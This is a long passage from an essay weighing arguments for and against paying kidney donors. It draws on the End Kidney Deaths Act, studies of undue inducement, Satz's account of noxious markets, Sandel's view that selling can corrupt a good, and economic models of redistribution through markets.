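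DocWire News' *End Kidney Deaths Act Introduced in Congress* (2024) reported that the sponsors of the first version expected it to save up to 100,000 lives and between $10 billion and $37 billion. About 500 Americans a year now give a kidney to a stranger. To save 100,000 people in ten years, with one donor each, the credit would have to attract an extra 10,000 donors a year, twenty times the current number. This roughly matches the Cato Institute table, which lists 14,000 extra donors at $45,000, but the table counts everyone who might give, including relatives who would not qualify.

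A man who had given a kidney to a stranger raised a simpler objection in a comment to McCormick, that the credit would also go to people like him, who would have donated anyway. McCormick answered that payment works in other markets, including plasma, but this doesn't address the cost. Paying the 500 people who already donate each year would cost $25 million a year. Held and colleagues estimate that a transplant now saves taxpayers $146,000, so each extra donor would save them about $96,000 after the credit. The bill would pay for itself if it attracted about 260 extra donors a year, a rise of roughly half. This is a much easier target than the sponsors' own, and counting donors would soon show whether the credit had reached it.

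Opponents are more worried about where the credit might lead. Noema's *How Much Is Your Kidney Worth?* reports that Gabriel Danovitch, who used to direct the kidney transplant programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, regards compensation as a slippery slope. Elaine Perlman, who campaigns for the bill, told the magazine that donation is painful work and that donors deserve pay for it. Danovitch is right that the bill is meant as a first step, as Roth and McCormick both say, but whether that counts against it depends on one's view of the later steps.

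Other proposals try only to stop donors from losing money. New York reimburses donors' expenses by law, and the Niskanen Center's *Saving lives and money by incentivizing living organ donation* describes a federal bill that would give a credit of up to $5,000 for costs that nobody else covers. The Living Donor Protection Act would stop insurers from refusing donors or charging them more. A Senate committee scheduled a vote on it for 26 February 2026, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Living Donor Protection Act Reaches Senate HELP Committee Markup* (2026). These measures face less opposition because they don't pay people to give a kidney, but for the same reason they would probably attract fewer donors.

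The End Kidney Deaths Act would cover kidneys removed after 31 December 2026. The present Congress ends three days later, and any bill not passed by then lapses, so supporters will probably have to introduce the act a third time.

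## Exploitation and inequality

Held and colleagues want to pay kidney donors in tax credits or insurance so that the offer won't tempt people desperate for cash. The End Kidney Deaths Act would spread its tax credit over five years, which would make it nearly useless to someone who needs rent money this week. An economist should find it puzzling to design a payment that desperate people can't use, since they gain more from money than anyone else.

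Critics of organ sales argue that a sale can be exploitative even when both sides consent and benefit. Suppose a woman owes a moneylender $2,000 and will lose her home if she doesn't pay. A patient who would gladly pay $100,000 for a kidney offers her $2,500. She understands the operation, thinks it over and accepts. Both judge themselves better off, so if the sale harms nobody else it is a Pareto improvement. Li quotes the philosopher Debra Satz, who says we are right to worry when poverty makes someone accept an offer that "no one with a decent alternative would ever accept". The woman's consent shows that selling was better than losing her home, but not that $2,500 was a fair price or that the patient did nothing wrong in offering so little.

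Better information and better hospitals would not answer this objection, because it does not depend on ignorance, fraud or bad surgery. An economist who measures welfare by preferences can regret the woman's debt but, as Li points out, has trouble explaining why it is wrong to profit from it, and even more trouble explaining why it is wrong to build a marketplace where people do so every day.

### Too much money or too little

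People make three different complaints about offers like this one, and often run them together.

Coercion is getting someone to do something by threatening to make her worse off if she refuses. The moneylender coerces the woman if he threatens to break her arm, but the patient does not coerce her with his offer, because refusing it leaves her where she was before he called. Poverty narrows her choices, and people sometimes say that it coerces her, but forbidding the patient's offer would not give her more choices.

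An undue inducement is an offer so large that it clouds a person's judgement and leads her to accept something she would refuse if she were thinking clearly.

Exploitation means taking advantage of someone's lack of alternatives. Critics accuse global kidney exchange of this when they say it profits from a poor couple's lack of medical care.

People who object to undue inducement think the pay is too high, while those who object to exploitation usually think it is too low, so a cap on payment might help with the first problem but makes the second worse. Yet regulators often cite both as reasons for a cap. In 2001 America's National Bioethics Advisory Commission warned that large payments to people in medical trials could undermine voluntary choice, exploit the disadvantaged and lead people to enrol against their better judgement. Ambuehl, Niederle and Roth (2015) report in *More Money, More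 Problems?* that guidelines in the European Union, India and Kenya contain similar language.

### Who thinks high pay is wrong

The three economists wanted to know whether ordinary people share the regulators' worry. They asked 1,445 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to imagine sitting on an ethics committee. The appendix to Ambuehl and colleagues' study describes the trial these people judged, which would test an Ebola vaccine for side effects on 100 women. It would take 40 hours, carry a low but real risk, and pay $50, $1,000 or $10,000. Each person judged one of these amounts first, then the other two.

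The researchers called a respondent an "economist" if she rated a payment of $10,000 as more ethical than one of $1,000, and an "ethicist" if she rated it as less ethical. Some respondents also read a short argument, based on Satz's work, that high pay might attract people who did not understand the trial or were not choosing freely.

| | "Economists" | "Ethicists" | Rated both the same |
|---|---|---|---|
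| Without the argument | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| With the argument | 34% | 27% | 39% |

Few people shared the regulators' worry unprompted. Reading the argument roughly doubled the share of "ethicists", but the "economists" still outnumbered them. The "ethicists" thought women who accepted $10,000 were more likely to regret it and had chosen less freely, but two-thirds of them thought some payment was more ethical than none. Richer, older and better-educated respondents were more likely to be "ethicists".

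Ambuehl and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of an observer who is richer than the seller. The observer correctly predicts what the seller will do, but judges whether it is good for her by imagining himself in her place with an amount of money between his own and hers.

Suppose a person will sell a kidney only if the payment is at least half her savings. A seller with $10,000 will accept $5,000. An observer with $90,000 imagines being in her position with $50,000, halfway between their savings, and thinks he would need $25,000. He will object to any price between $5,000 and $25,000, although she would accept it. This range widens as she gets poorer or he gets richer.

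The observer would not object to her sale at $30,000, so in this model he always prefers that a given seller be paid more. But a higher price also attracts new sellers. Someone else with $10,000 might dislike the operation so much that she would sell only if the payment at least tripled her savings. She will accept $30,000, but the observer, who imagines having $50,000, thinks he would need $100,000. If there are many sellers like her, he may think the higher price made the market worse. The model also implies that observers will object least to payment in kind, such as a kidney for a kidney, because the observer and the seller then have no reason to disagree about what money is worth.

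The economists built this model after seeing the survey answers, so the survey can't test it. The model also seems to fit poorly with the finding that people who had thought of joining a medical study for money were more likely than others to be "ethicists", although one might expect them to judge the offer from the participants' point of view.

### Insects

In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) tested whether high pay clouds judgement, which a survey of opinions cannot show. In the first experiment, he offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, including mealworms and mole crickets. Before deciding, most could watch either a video giving reasons to eat insects or one giving reasons not to. The students then saw, touched and smelled the insects and stated the lowest payment they would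 accept to eat them. If a student had agreed to $30 but now wanted $45, Ambuehl counted the agreement as a mistake that cost her $15.

The higher payment affected what students chose to learn. With $3 on offer, 81 per cent picked the encouraging video, and with $30 on offer, 89 per cent did, as defenders of caps would expect. But about a fifth of the choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30.

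Ambuehl then asked whether any way of weighing losses against gains could justify allowing the $3 offer and banning the $30 one, as a cap does. On his main figures, allowing the $3 offer required a dollar lost to count for less than about a quarter as much as a dollar gained, and banning the $30 offer required it to count for more than about ten times as much, so no single weight could justify both. On more cautious assumptions, the threshold for banning the $30 offer fell to about 1.6 times, but no weight justified allowing the $3 offer. Someone who cares a great deal about losses therefore has a reason to ban the offer altogether, but not to keep the pay low.

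In a second experiment, 58 German students could accept a risk of losing €100 in return for a payment of €20 to €80. Higher payments again changed whose advice they sought and made them somewhat too optimistic, but did not make their decisions much worse. The result held in a further experiment where the loss came three months after the payment.

Ambuehl also shows that choosing encouraging information can be rational. As the pay for a job abroad rises, missing the job becomes a worse mistake than going, so a sensible person stops looking for reasons to stay at home and looks up how to get a visa.

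This is good evidence against caps in transactions like those he studied, but weaker evidence about kidneys, because the students were not poor, the sums were small and no mistake had lifelong consequences. Ambuehl treats the worry that payment attracts the poor as a separate question, and wants similar experiments on real transactions such as egg donation.

*The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* accepts that large payments do not distort how people see risks, but defends limits on payments that undermine the voluntariness of a choice. I doubt that a cap would help, because it makes an offer easier to refuse only by making it less worth accepting. An offer that is hard to refuse because it is so good is no more objectionable than a good salary. If it is hard to refuse because the alternative is losing one's home, a smaller offer leaves that alternative as bad as before.

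### Satz's four marks

The best-known account of exploitation in this debate is Satz's *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), which describes four marks of a noxious market. Fleurbaey's review, *Debra Satz, Why Some Things Should not Be for Sale*, gives an example of each.

| Mark | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme harm to individuals | Consequences | A loan that makes the borrower a bonded labourer if he defaults |
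| Harm to society | Consequences | A market in votes, which creates a lower class of citizens who have sold theirs |
| Weak knowledge or agency | Conditions people start from | A woman who agrees to bear a child for someone else and can't foresee how she will feel |
| Extreme vulnerability | Conditions people start from | Dangerous jobs at poor pay, taken by workers who have no alternative |

Any market may show some of these marks slightly. According to *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets* (2013), Satz thinks a high score on one mark, or on several together, can make a market noxious, and she offers rough guidelines instead of strict conditions.

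Roth's test handles the first two marks well because they concern what a market does, but the other two are harder. Suppose a dentist sells a kidney to buy a boat and the woman in debt sells hers to keep her home. Both get the same price and recover equally well. A list of who got what would show no difference between the sales, though Satz would see one. In Li's broader sense, a consequence is a full state of the world, so a designer could add the woman's debt to the list. But Roth compares rules, and she is in debt before the sale whether or not the law allows it, so her debt doesn't affect the comparison. For her, the comparison includes only the difference that selling makes, which she says is a gain.

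Satz (2023), in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*, writes that such background circumstances can "infect" the morality of a market. She does not call for banning every affected market, because bans often just drive the trade underground, and she gives kidneys as an example. She prefers to reduce the weakness itself, for instance by strengthening workers' bargaining power.

Satz leaves it to judgement how bad a market has to be to count as noxious. Robeyns (2012), in *Roth and Satz on repugnant/noxious markets*, thinks this sensible but warns that the judgement may reflect local attitudes. Satz objects to prostitution mainly because it makes women as a group less equal to men. Robeyns doubts this, and suggests it might not hold in a country with fewer taboos about sex. Kapstein (2011), in a review of *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, complains that Satz says too little about what a "society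 of equals" is for anyone to apply the standard. Fleurbaey objects that her marks of a noxious market apply more widely than she allows. Even the food market can poison or mislead people and sell the poor the least healthy calories, so he would look for bad trades within every market instead of sorting markets into good and bad.

Satz's strongest argument about kidneys concerns consequences. In *The Moral Limits of Markets*, Satz (2008) argues that regulation can ease the problems of inequality and weak agency, but that some people's freedom to sell can reduce the options of people who don't want to. Her example is lenders, who can't ask for a kidney where sales are banned but can once they are legal, so a borrower who wants to keep both kidneys may have to pay more for a loan or go without. Fleurbaey mentions poor Indians whom lenders refused because they would not offer an organ as security.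 Pomona College's *Kidney Markets* (2023) quotes Satz's view that nobody should have to "pay a cost for refusing to sell their body parts".

Roth's test can take this harm into account, but the trials he recommends might miss it. Lenders have no reason to change their terms for a few hundred donors, but they might if 70,000 people a year were collecting $80,000 each. A law could forbid lenders to ask, but it could hardly stop relatives from asking.

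Satz and Roth, colleagues at Stanford, debated payment for kidneys there in April 2024. Satz has since reviewed Roth's book *Moral Economics* for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, which lists the review as forthcoming.

### What follows if the price is unfair

A ban takes an option away from the woman in debt without reducing what she owes. She may still lose her home, or take a dangerous but legal job. If we object to the sale because she had no decent alternative, it seems odd to respond by removing the option she preferred.

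A harder version of this reply starts from the premise that the patient had no duty to deal with her at all. If he had stayed at home, she would have lost her house, and few people would have blamed him. So how can paying her $2,500 be worse than paying her nothing? The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called the idea behind this question the nonworseness claim, which holds that a deal can't be morally worse than no deal if it is better for both parties and harms nobody else.

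I think the best answer is that some duties arise only when people choose to deal with each other. Nobody has to employ a cleaner, but anyone who does must pay her decently. The patient may pay the woman a fair price or leave her alone, but he may not pay her $2,500. The uncomfortable result is that some patients would leave her alone when she would have preferred the $2,500. But this answer explains how the sale could be objectionable even though it didn't harm her.

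A minimum price forbids unfair deals but allows fair ones, while a ban forbids both. So an objection to exploitation supports a ban only if no price would be fair, or if nobody could enforce the minimum. The private deals in Iran show that a minimum may be unenforceable. In the commentary that Roth posted, Kojima argues that regulations, like prohibitions, fail unless somebody monitors, updates and enforces them.

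Other rules could address other marks of exploitation. Insurance and follow-up care reduce the harm to donors. Screening, independent advice and a waiting period help people who don't understand what they are agreeing to. None of these rules reduces poverty, and Fleurbaey's remedy for vulnerability is redistribution.

Some protections also work by excluding the people they are meant to protect. A six-month waiting period would save the woman from a rash decision, but she would lose the house in the meantime. The five-year tax credit has the same drawback. If most donors under the Act turned out to be comfortably off, its supporters could say that it had exploited nobody, but a poor person might object that it had offered her nothing.

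### Counting a poor person's dollar for more

Economists usually add up gains in dollars and count everyone's dollars equally. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, drop this assumption. In their model, buyers and sellers differ in how much they want a good and in how much an extra dollar matters to them, and the designer knows neither. She looks for the rule that gives people the greatest total benefit. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, participation must be voluntary and the market can trade only existing goods.

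A market designer might give more weight to a poor person's dollar because it does that person more good, or because the designer thinks fairness requires it. In a supplement, Dworczak and colleagues prove that the two approaches lead to the same mathematical problem, so the designer needn't choose between them.

An invented example shows how this can justify interfering with prices. Sixty well-off patients would each pay up to $40,000 for a kidney. Of 200 possible sellers, 100 are poor. Fifty of the poor would sell for $5,000 and fifty for $15,000. The other 100 are better off and would want $50,000.

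In a free market the price settles at $15,000, because patients need ten sellers from the second group of fifty and those sellers compete with one another.

A second rule sets a higher price for buyers than for sellers. Patients pay $30,000, sellers still get $15,000, and the state divides the difference equally among all 200 possible sellers, who get $4,500 each whether or not they sell.

A third rule sets a minimum price of $30,000. All 100 poor people now want to sell, so a lottery picks 60 of them, on average 30 from each group.

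| Rule | Patients' gain | Poor group's gain | Better-off group's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | $1,500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Price gap | $600,000 | $950,000 | $450,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Minimum price and lottery | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,800,000 |

The minimum price wastes $200,000 because the lottery replaces 20 people who would have sold for $5,000 with 20 who mind the operation more. The price gap wastes nothing here because every patient is willing to pay $30,000, but in a real market some buyers would drop out.

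If every dollar counts equally, the free market and the price gap tie for best. If a poor person's dollar counts for any more than other people's, the price gap beats the free market, and if it counts for more than 1.8 times as much, the minimum price is best, despite the waste. Half the proceeds of the price gap go to people who are not poor, while only poor people enter the lottery, because nobody else will sell at $30,000.

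This matches the general result of Dworczak and colleagues. They find that when one side of a market is much poorer than the other, the best rule works like a tax, in which buyers pay more than sellers receive and the difference goes to the poorer side. When there is great inequality within a side, price controls may be best even though they lead to rationing. In an earlier version of the paper, they cite rent control and Iran's minimum price for kidneys as existing examples of regulation.

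The argument assumes that the government can't redistribute income well enough in other ways. If it could, it would do better to leave the market alone and give money to the poor. The argument also assumes that people can't avoid the rule. In the example, a patient and a seller who met privately and agreed on $22,000 would both do better than under the price gap. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which a planner controls only part of a market and consumers can always buy privately.

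### What the weights leave out

Giving more weight to a poor person's dollar captures an important part of Satz's objection. It explains why the price matters even when both sides agree to it. The usual unweighted sum of gains can't explain this, because a lower price only moves money from seller to buyer. The woman who gets $2,500 for a kidney worth $100,000 to the patient has received far too little, and a designer can now say so on grounds of welfare alone.

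The model leaves out sellers' weak knowledge, because it assumes that they know what a kidney is worth to them. It also leaves out the pressure on borrowers who don't want to sell, since the sum covers only gains from the sale and the shared proceeds. Even among the poor, the minimum price treats people unevenly. Twenty of the fifty who would sell for $5,000 lose the lottery and get nothing, although all fifty would have sold in the free market.

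In this model, a ban never comes out best, however heavily the designer weighs the poor. People sell only if they gain by it, so each sale by a poor person adds to the total, and adds more as the weight rises. In the earlier example of three kidney rules, one way of judging instead subtracted 1.5 lives for every poor person who sold. A designer using either method would claim to care especially about the poor, but the first would conclude that poor people should get more from selling, and the second that fewer of them should sell.

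Whether a higher price answers the complaint about vulnerability, Satz's fourth mark, depends on why vulnerability is bad. If it is bad because vulnerable people get bad deals, a high enough price solves the problem. But if it is wrong in itself to get an organ from someone because she is poor, paying her more makes her better off without removing the wrong. The minimum price is hard to defend on this second view, because it gets money to the poor by relying on nobody else being willing to sell.

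Evidence can't settle the dispute over exploitation, but it could make the argument less one-sided. The people who judge these sales are usually richer than the potential sellers, and in the model of the observer that difference alone is enough to make them object. Ambuehl and colleagues therefore suggest that an ethics committee ask people with the same income as the likely participants whether they find high payments repugnant.

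## Dignity, social meaning and the purpose of taboos

Many people would object to a dentist selling a kidney to buy a boat, even if he got a fair price and was not poor, ignorant or exploited. Some think it undignified for anyone to sell part of his body, and others fear that a society in which people sell kidneys will come to think of bodies differently. These objections don't depend on harm to the buyer or the seller, so better screening, higher prices and free insurance would not resolve them.

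### What a sale does to the thing sold

In *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (2013) separates two complaints about markets. One is that they are unfair to people with little money. The other is that they corrupt some goods, meaning they treat a good according to "a lower mode of valuation than is appropriate to it".

Sandel gives the example of lobbyists who pay firms about $50 an hour to have someone queue for seats at congressional hearings. Congress could ease the unfairness by taxing these lobbyists and spending the money on vouchers that let ordinary citizens use the same service. Sandel thinks something would still be wrong, because access to Congress ought to express equal citizenship and the firms have made it a product.

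His argument against selling a particular thing needs three premises:

1. Selling the thing changes what it means.
2. That meaning matters to people who take no part in the sale.
3. The loss of meaning outweighs the gains from the sale, or outranks them, so that no gain could make up for it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a reason why outsiders should care. *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (Anderson 1993) argues that a commitment to freedom itself justifies stricter limits on markets than liberals had recognised. A Pomona College course handout, *Anderson's criticism of markets*, outlines her argument. People value things in different ways, and markets suit only some of those ways. Letting people buy and sell a good can make it impossible to value it in another way. If freedom means having many significant ways to express what one values, then limiting markets can leave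 people freer.

Anderson's claim contradicts Arrow's view that a market adds an option and leaves the old ones in place. An example from Roth shows how she could be right. Dinner guests may bring wine or return the invitation, but a guest who offered to pay for the meal would probably not be invited again. If paying became normal, a guest who brought only wine would look stingy, and a host who refused money would seem to be making a point. Hospitality would still be allowed, but it would be harder to offer.

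### Theatre seats, pardons and kidneys

New York's Public Theater puts on free Shakespeare in Central Park, and some people hire others to queue for them. Li quotes Sandel's description of these performances as "a gift the city gives itself", which paid queuing undermines. The damage depends on how many seats are bought this way, since hardly anyone would notice one in a hundred, but if half were, the evening would be much like any other at the theatre. It also depends on what New Yorkers think, and according to the Harvard Gazette's *Modern life at a cost* (2012), many Americans would not object to people queuing for the free tickets and reselling them.

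The gains are small too, since a few busy people save a morning and a few others earn some money. Even a slight loss of meaning could outweigh them, and the theatre could easily avoid that loss. Sandel suggests a lottery with non-transferable tickets for Congress, and this would work equally well in the park.

The sale of indulgences changed much more. Martin Luther's Ninety-Five Theses, which Li quotes, object that a coin in the collection chest may increase avarice, but the Church's intercession depends on God's choice alone. On this view the buyer got no pardon at all, much as someone who hires a friend does not get a friend. Other believers cared about the sale because they depended on the same Church for their own pardons. The harm was enormous, at least for anyone who counts the division of Western Christianity as a loss, which a Lutheran might not. No adviser could have quantified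 it for Pope Leo beforehand.

A kidney is different because, as Sandel admits, a bought one works as well as a donated one. If selling kidneys changes anything, it changes how people think about bodies, which they might come to see as collections of spare parts. That could matter to many outsiders, including people who donated a kidney and now learn what they could have sold it for. But sales would save perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 lives a year, on the earlier and more cautious American estimate. It is hard to believe that a change in attitudes could outweigh that unless it led people to treat one another much worse. Someone who opposes kidney sales because of what they mean will therefore probably have to say that this meaning matters more than the lives saved.

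Sandel thinks Roth cannot stay out of this argument. He complains that Roth treats repugnance as a social fact and designs ways around it, without asking which cases are prejudice and which deserve respect. Some people think moving an organ from one body to another violates the body's integrity, so they should reject kidney exchange as well as sale. Others object only to treating bodies as property, so they can accept exchange. A third group thinks we own our bodies and may sell what we like. Anyone who designs a kidney exchange has already decided against people who reject all transplants. Roth could stay neutral between the other two views only while he was not proposing payment.

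### Conventions that cost lives

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, philosophers who defend markets in almost everything, reply that a sale means whatever a society takes it to mean. In *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015), a summary of their article on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, they compare such meanings to those of words, since "cat" could have referred to dogs. They argue that if, by some quirk of physics, an infant died whenever anyone said "I respect you as an end in yourself!", we would have to stop saying it and find another way to show respect.

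Some real conventions have also done harm. A society that regards anaesthesia as contempt for God's will lets its patients suffer, and one that regards life insurance as a wish to profit from death leaves orphans to depend on charity. Brennan and Jaworski conclude that if organ sales would save many lives without exploiting anyone, people should change what they take such sales to mean. They add that anyone who can't wait for the rest of society may buy and sell in the meantime. They apply this only where there is no separate objection, such as a violation of rights. In their book, *Markets without Limits*, they defend a more general rule that people may do for money whatever they may do for free.

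Satz agrees with part of this, although she wants to limit some markets. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, she notes that a believer can buy a Bible without thinking that its price measures its worth, and that a paid carer can love the children she looks after. Taylor argues in *Satz and Semiotics* (2020) that Brennan and Jaworski were mistaken to count her among their targets.

Other philosophers think the reply misses Sandel's point. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, accepts that a sale is not wrong merely because it symbolises something bad. But he argues that a man who tells a cruel joke about his mother disrespects her, even in a society where such jokes symbolise strength and independence. Similarly, someone who bids for a child at an adoption auction may be valuing the child in a way that nobody should, whatever his neighbours take the bid to mean.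 Layman does not say whether any particular sale is wrong for this reason. To use his argument against kidney sales, a critic would have to explain why accepting money for a kidney is disrespectful when giving one away is admirable, and people who favour payment deny that there is such a difference.

Sparks (2017), in *Can't Buy Me Love*, argues that buying a thing expresses a preference for it over the alternatives, and that no society can change this part of a sale's meaning. Some goods can come only as gifts, such as a vote cast out of approval for the candidate. A politician who keeps buying votes shows that she cares more about winning than about approval, and a country that lets her do so shows that it places little value on approval either. Sparks's argument is strongest against vote buying and much weaker against kidney sales, because a patient with no willing donor is not turning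 down a gift.

*Markets, Interpersonal Practices, and Signal Distortion* contains a defence of such conventions that Brennan and Jaworski should take more seriously, because it rests on consequences. People show care and esteem partly through what they do unpaid, and payment would make those signals harder to read. If the state paid kidney donors $80,000, a woman who donated to her brother could not show her motive as clearly. But she could refuse the money, which might show her motive better than an unpaid gift does now.

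### Dwarfs, wives and jockeys

Roth mentions wife carrying to show how hard repugnance is to predict. According to Thornton (2014), he has also pointed out that the objection to dwarf tossing can't be about size, since people like horse racing and jockeys are small. Robeyns thinks we can explain these reactions if we talk about values. She suggests that dwarf tossing violates human dignity because it uses a person's physical vulnerability and so reduces him to an object, while wife carrying does not.

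Vulnerability can't be the whole difference between dwarf tossing and wife carrying, because wife carrying also depends on one partner being light enough to lift. It is more helpful to ask whether the person is treated as an object. A carried wife belongs to a team and shares its victory, and a jockey rides the horse, but a thrown man plays no active part in the contest.

The Frenchman who went to court to keep his job being thrown had a different idea of his own dignity from the people who banned it. Justifying the ban against his wishes requires arguing either that he is mistaken about his dignity or that the dignity of other people is at stake. Strangers might treat other people with dwarfism worse after watching one thrown for fun. Researchers could look for that effect, but they could not show by experiment that he is wrong about his own dignity.

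Robeyns has a more general criticism of Roth's method. Roth wants to know whether a market, a lottery, rationing or regulation is the best way to allocate a good, and she says he can't answer without stating which values matter. In the park, a market would give the seats to those who would pay most, a queue to those with time to wait, and a lottery to people chosen by luck. Knowing who would get the seats under each rule would not tell us which rule was best.

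This was a fair criticism of Roth's 2007 paper, which describes repugnance without judging it. It is less true of *Moral Economics*. On his blog, Roth says *The Economist* understood the big picture when it described him as believing in bodily autonomy and in "not accepting unnecessary deaths to spare some people from feeling squeamish". These values favour payment over a ban. But "squeamish" implies that objectors have only a feeling and no reason, which Sandel and Robeyns dispute.

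### Avent's walls

People often can't explain their taboos. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about an adult brother and sister who secretly sleep together on holiday, with contraception, and come to no harm. Many still called it wrong but couldn't say why. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that disgust at some markets is similar. On this view, our moral feelings evolved partly to solve the problems of small societies and are often poor guides to making laws for large ones.

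The journalist Ryan Avent (2026), in *What is repugnance and why does it matter?*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that people may hold a taboo without knowing its purpose. If he wanted to open up the ground floor of his house, he ought to find out what the walls support before knocking them down, even if he could see no purpose in them. Some taboos may also be "load-bearing". Shared beliefs guide how members of a group behave, and people who make those beliefs part of their identity will act on them even against their own interests. Avent thinks professions, churches and democracies all depend on this. By his account, when he raised the matter with Roth in 2018, Roth saw no need to investigate it.

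Avent doesn't want to keep every taboo. When a taboo serves no purpose, he would rather show religious groups that it conflicts with their own commitments than lecture them about gains from trade. He credits Roth with warning other economists that cost-benefit arguments often fail to persuade in such cases. He worries that legal kidney sales might make it harder for society to become more generous, when a more generous society with better technology might save more patients without a market.

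Roth's test allows for such an effect, but nobody knows how much weight to give it. Suppose that a reform would save 1,000 lives a year but might destroy a habit of generosity that saves 30,000. If the chance of this is one in twenty, the expected loss is 1,500 lives a year and the reform is a mistake, but if it is one in fifty, the expected loss is 600 and the reform is worthwhile. No study of kidney donors could establish which probability is more accurate.

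But anyone could have made the same calculation about anaesthesia or life insurance. Avent's comparison also leaves out the harm done by waiting, because kidney patients die while others consider what a taboo might be supporting, whereas nobody dies while he works out which walls to keep. It seems fair to ask anyone who gives this reason for delay to say specifically what they think would collapse.

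### Slippery slopes

People who fear a slippery slope make specific guesses, and Roth is more sympathetic to them than many economists are. In 2007 he listed the fears of critics who thought kidney sales would spread into other contracts. Satz's worry about loans is among them. The critics also feared that people might have to pay a hospital bill with a kidney, or might lose welfare payments or student aid because they still had one to sell. Roth compared this to the economist Kaushik Basu's argument about contracts that permit sexual harassment. Each worker who signed one might think the job worth it, but those who refused would be at a disadvantage in finding work.

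Roth also challenged readers to be consistent, noting that most of the arguments for letting a consenting adult sell a kidney would also justify selling an eye, an arm or a heart. The fear about loans, by contrast, is a prediction. Someone who defends kidney sales on consent alone cannot meet Roth's challenge, but someone who points to the low risk can meet it easily, since a person lives well with one kidney and dies without a heart.

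Past experience offers some evidence about these predictions. The physician Benjamin Hippen notes that doctors once feared a slippery slope if they accepted kidneys from living donors unrelated to the patient. Such donors now provide a substantial share of kidneys, and hospitals have not started buying kidneys.

The trade in dead bodies did expand. In the 1820s British anatomists bought corpses from grave robbers because the law let them dissect only executed murderers. Parliament widened the legal supply in 1832. Surgeons now use bones from a legal international trade, and museums exhibit partly dissected bodies in artful poses. Few people would want to return to grave robbing, despite scandals such as the sale of body parts from the broadcaster Alistair Cooke, whose age and cause of death the sellers had falsified.

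A critic could reply that he predicted our comfort, since people at the bottom of a slippery slope have got used to being there. Layman says something similar about a proposed American market in bets on terrorist attacks. If betting on such deaths is ugly, it would still be ugly once everybody accepted it. So people no longer minding a practice is weak evidence that it does no harm, and how they behave in other ways is better evidence.

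### Finding out what a taboo does

Someone who thinks a taboo serves a purpose should say what harm would follow without it. For example, a critic of kidney sales might predict that hospitals would take less care of poor patients, which researchers could test by comparing Iran with its neighbours before and after 1988. Predicting only that people would sell kidneys repeats the taboo without naming a harm. Because the United States has paid for plasma for decades, researchers could also test whether Americans have become less willing to help the sick than people in countries that forbid payment. If researchers repeatedly looked for the harms critics predicted and failed to find them, Avent's warning would be much less convincing for that taboo.

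Sandel describes a study of a social norm that resembles a taboo. When some Israeli childcare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Lateness had made them feel guilty towards the teachers who had to stay, but they came to treat the fine as the price of a service. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, the economists who ran the study, also found that parents went on coming late after the centres dropped the fine. The guilt that had kept them punctual did not return. If larger taboos can be lost in the same way, Roth's habit of trying a rule and reversing it when it fails is less safe than it sounds.

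Sandel also cites a survey in a Swiss town, in which 51 per cent of residents said they would accept a nuclear waste site if parliament chose their town. When the researchers added a yearly payment to every resident, the figure fell to 25 per cent. Of those who turned down the money, 83 per cent said they could not be bribed. This is weaker evidence than the parents' behaviour, because residents were only saying what they would do.

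Both cases concern small communities and habits that people could easily describe. They support Sandel's claim that a price can change what an act means, but they can't show that any taboo on the scale of the ban on kidney sales does more good than harm.

### Objections that no list of effects can hold

A longer list of consequences can include much of what worries these critics, such as lenders demanding kidneys or neighbours losing their public spirit. It can even include public spirit as something valuable in itself, as Sandel sees it, and not only as a cheaper alternative to paying people. Sandel discusses a proposal to let rich countries pay others to take in their share of refugees, and says one might find it degrading and still conclude that it does more good than harm. Anyone who reasons like that is weighing consequences against each other, as Roth does.

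In 2000, Pope John Paul II told transplant surgeons that trade in organs is morally unacceptable because using the body as an object violates human dignity. He was not weighing consequences, so a consequentialist who counted each sale as a loss of dignity would misrepresent his objection. Suppose a hospital director who agrees with the Pope could buy one kidney today and thereby ruin a broker who would otherwise buy five. If sales were simply losses to count, she ought to buy it, because one is fewer than five. She would refuse, because her principle is that she must not buy kidneys, not that she should keep the number of purchases low.

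Religious traditions do not all agree with the Pope. Roth cites the eminent rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, who held that a person who sells a kidney to save a life does a good deed, even if he would not have given it without payment. Auerbach added that the community should examine its conscience for letting anyone become so desperate.

Market designers can tell the hospital director what a rule would require of her, even though they can't refute her with evidence. A law that let hospitals choose whether to handle paid donations would allow her to keep to her principle. The American plan to make the government the only buyer would protect sellers from private deals, but it would use her taxes to buy kidneys. Someone who objects to taking part may therefore prefer the first law, even though the American plan has better safeguards.

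## Who decides which outcomes are good

The hospital director can decide for herself what to do, but a country has to have one law on paying donors, and that law applies to people who would judge its results quite differently. Somebody therefore has to choose the standard for judging those results. An economist who recommends whichever rule best satisfies people's preferences has already chosen a standard, perhaps without noticing.

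Li proposes informed neutrality as a way for designers to be useful without deciding which outcomes are good. The designer works out what a rule would lead to, then describes the result in terms that people with different moral views care about, such as fairness, welfare, liberty and privacy. Li calls these descriptions intermediate judgements. One of his examples is that donors in a kidney chain are free to break their promise to donate, though most keep it. The overall judgement of whether a country should adopt the rule depends on these descriptions, and Li leaves it to policymakers, the people affected and ethicists.

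In the invented country with three rules for kidneys, a designer following Li would report how many transplants and poor paid donors each rule produced. She would not decide how to weigh a poor donor's sale against lives saved, or whether to rule out payment altogether.

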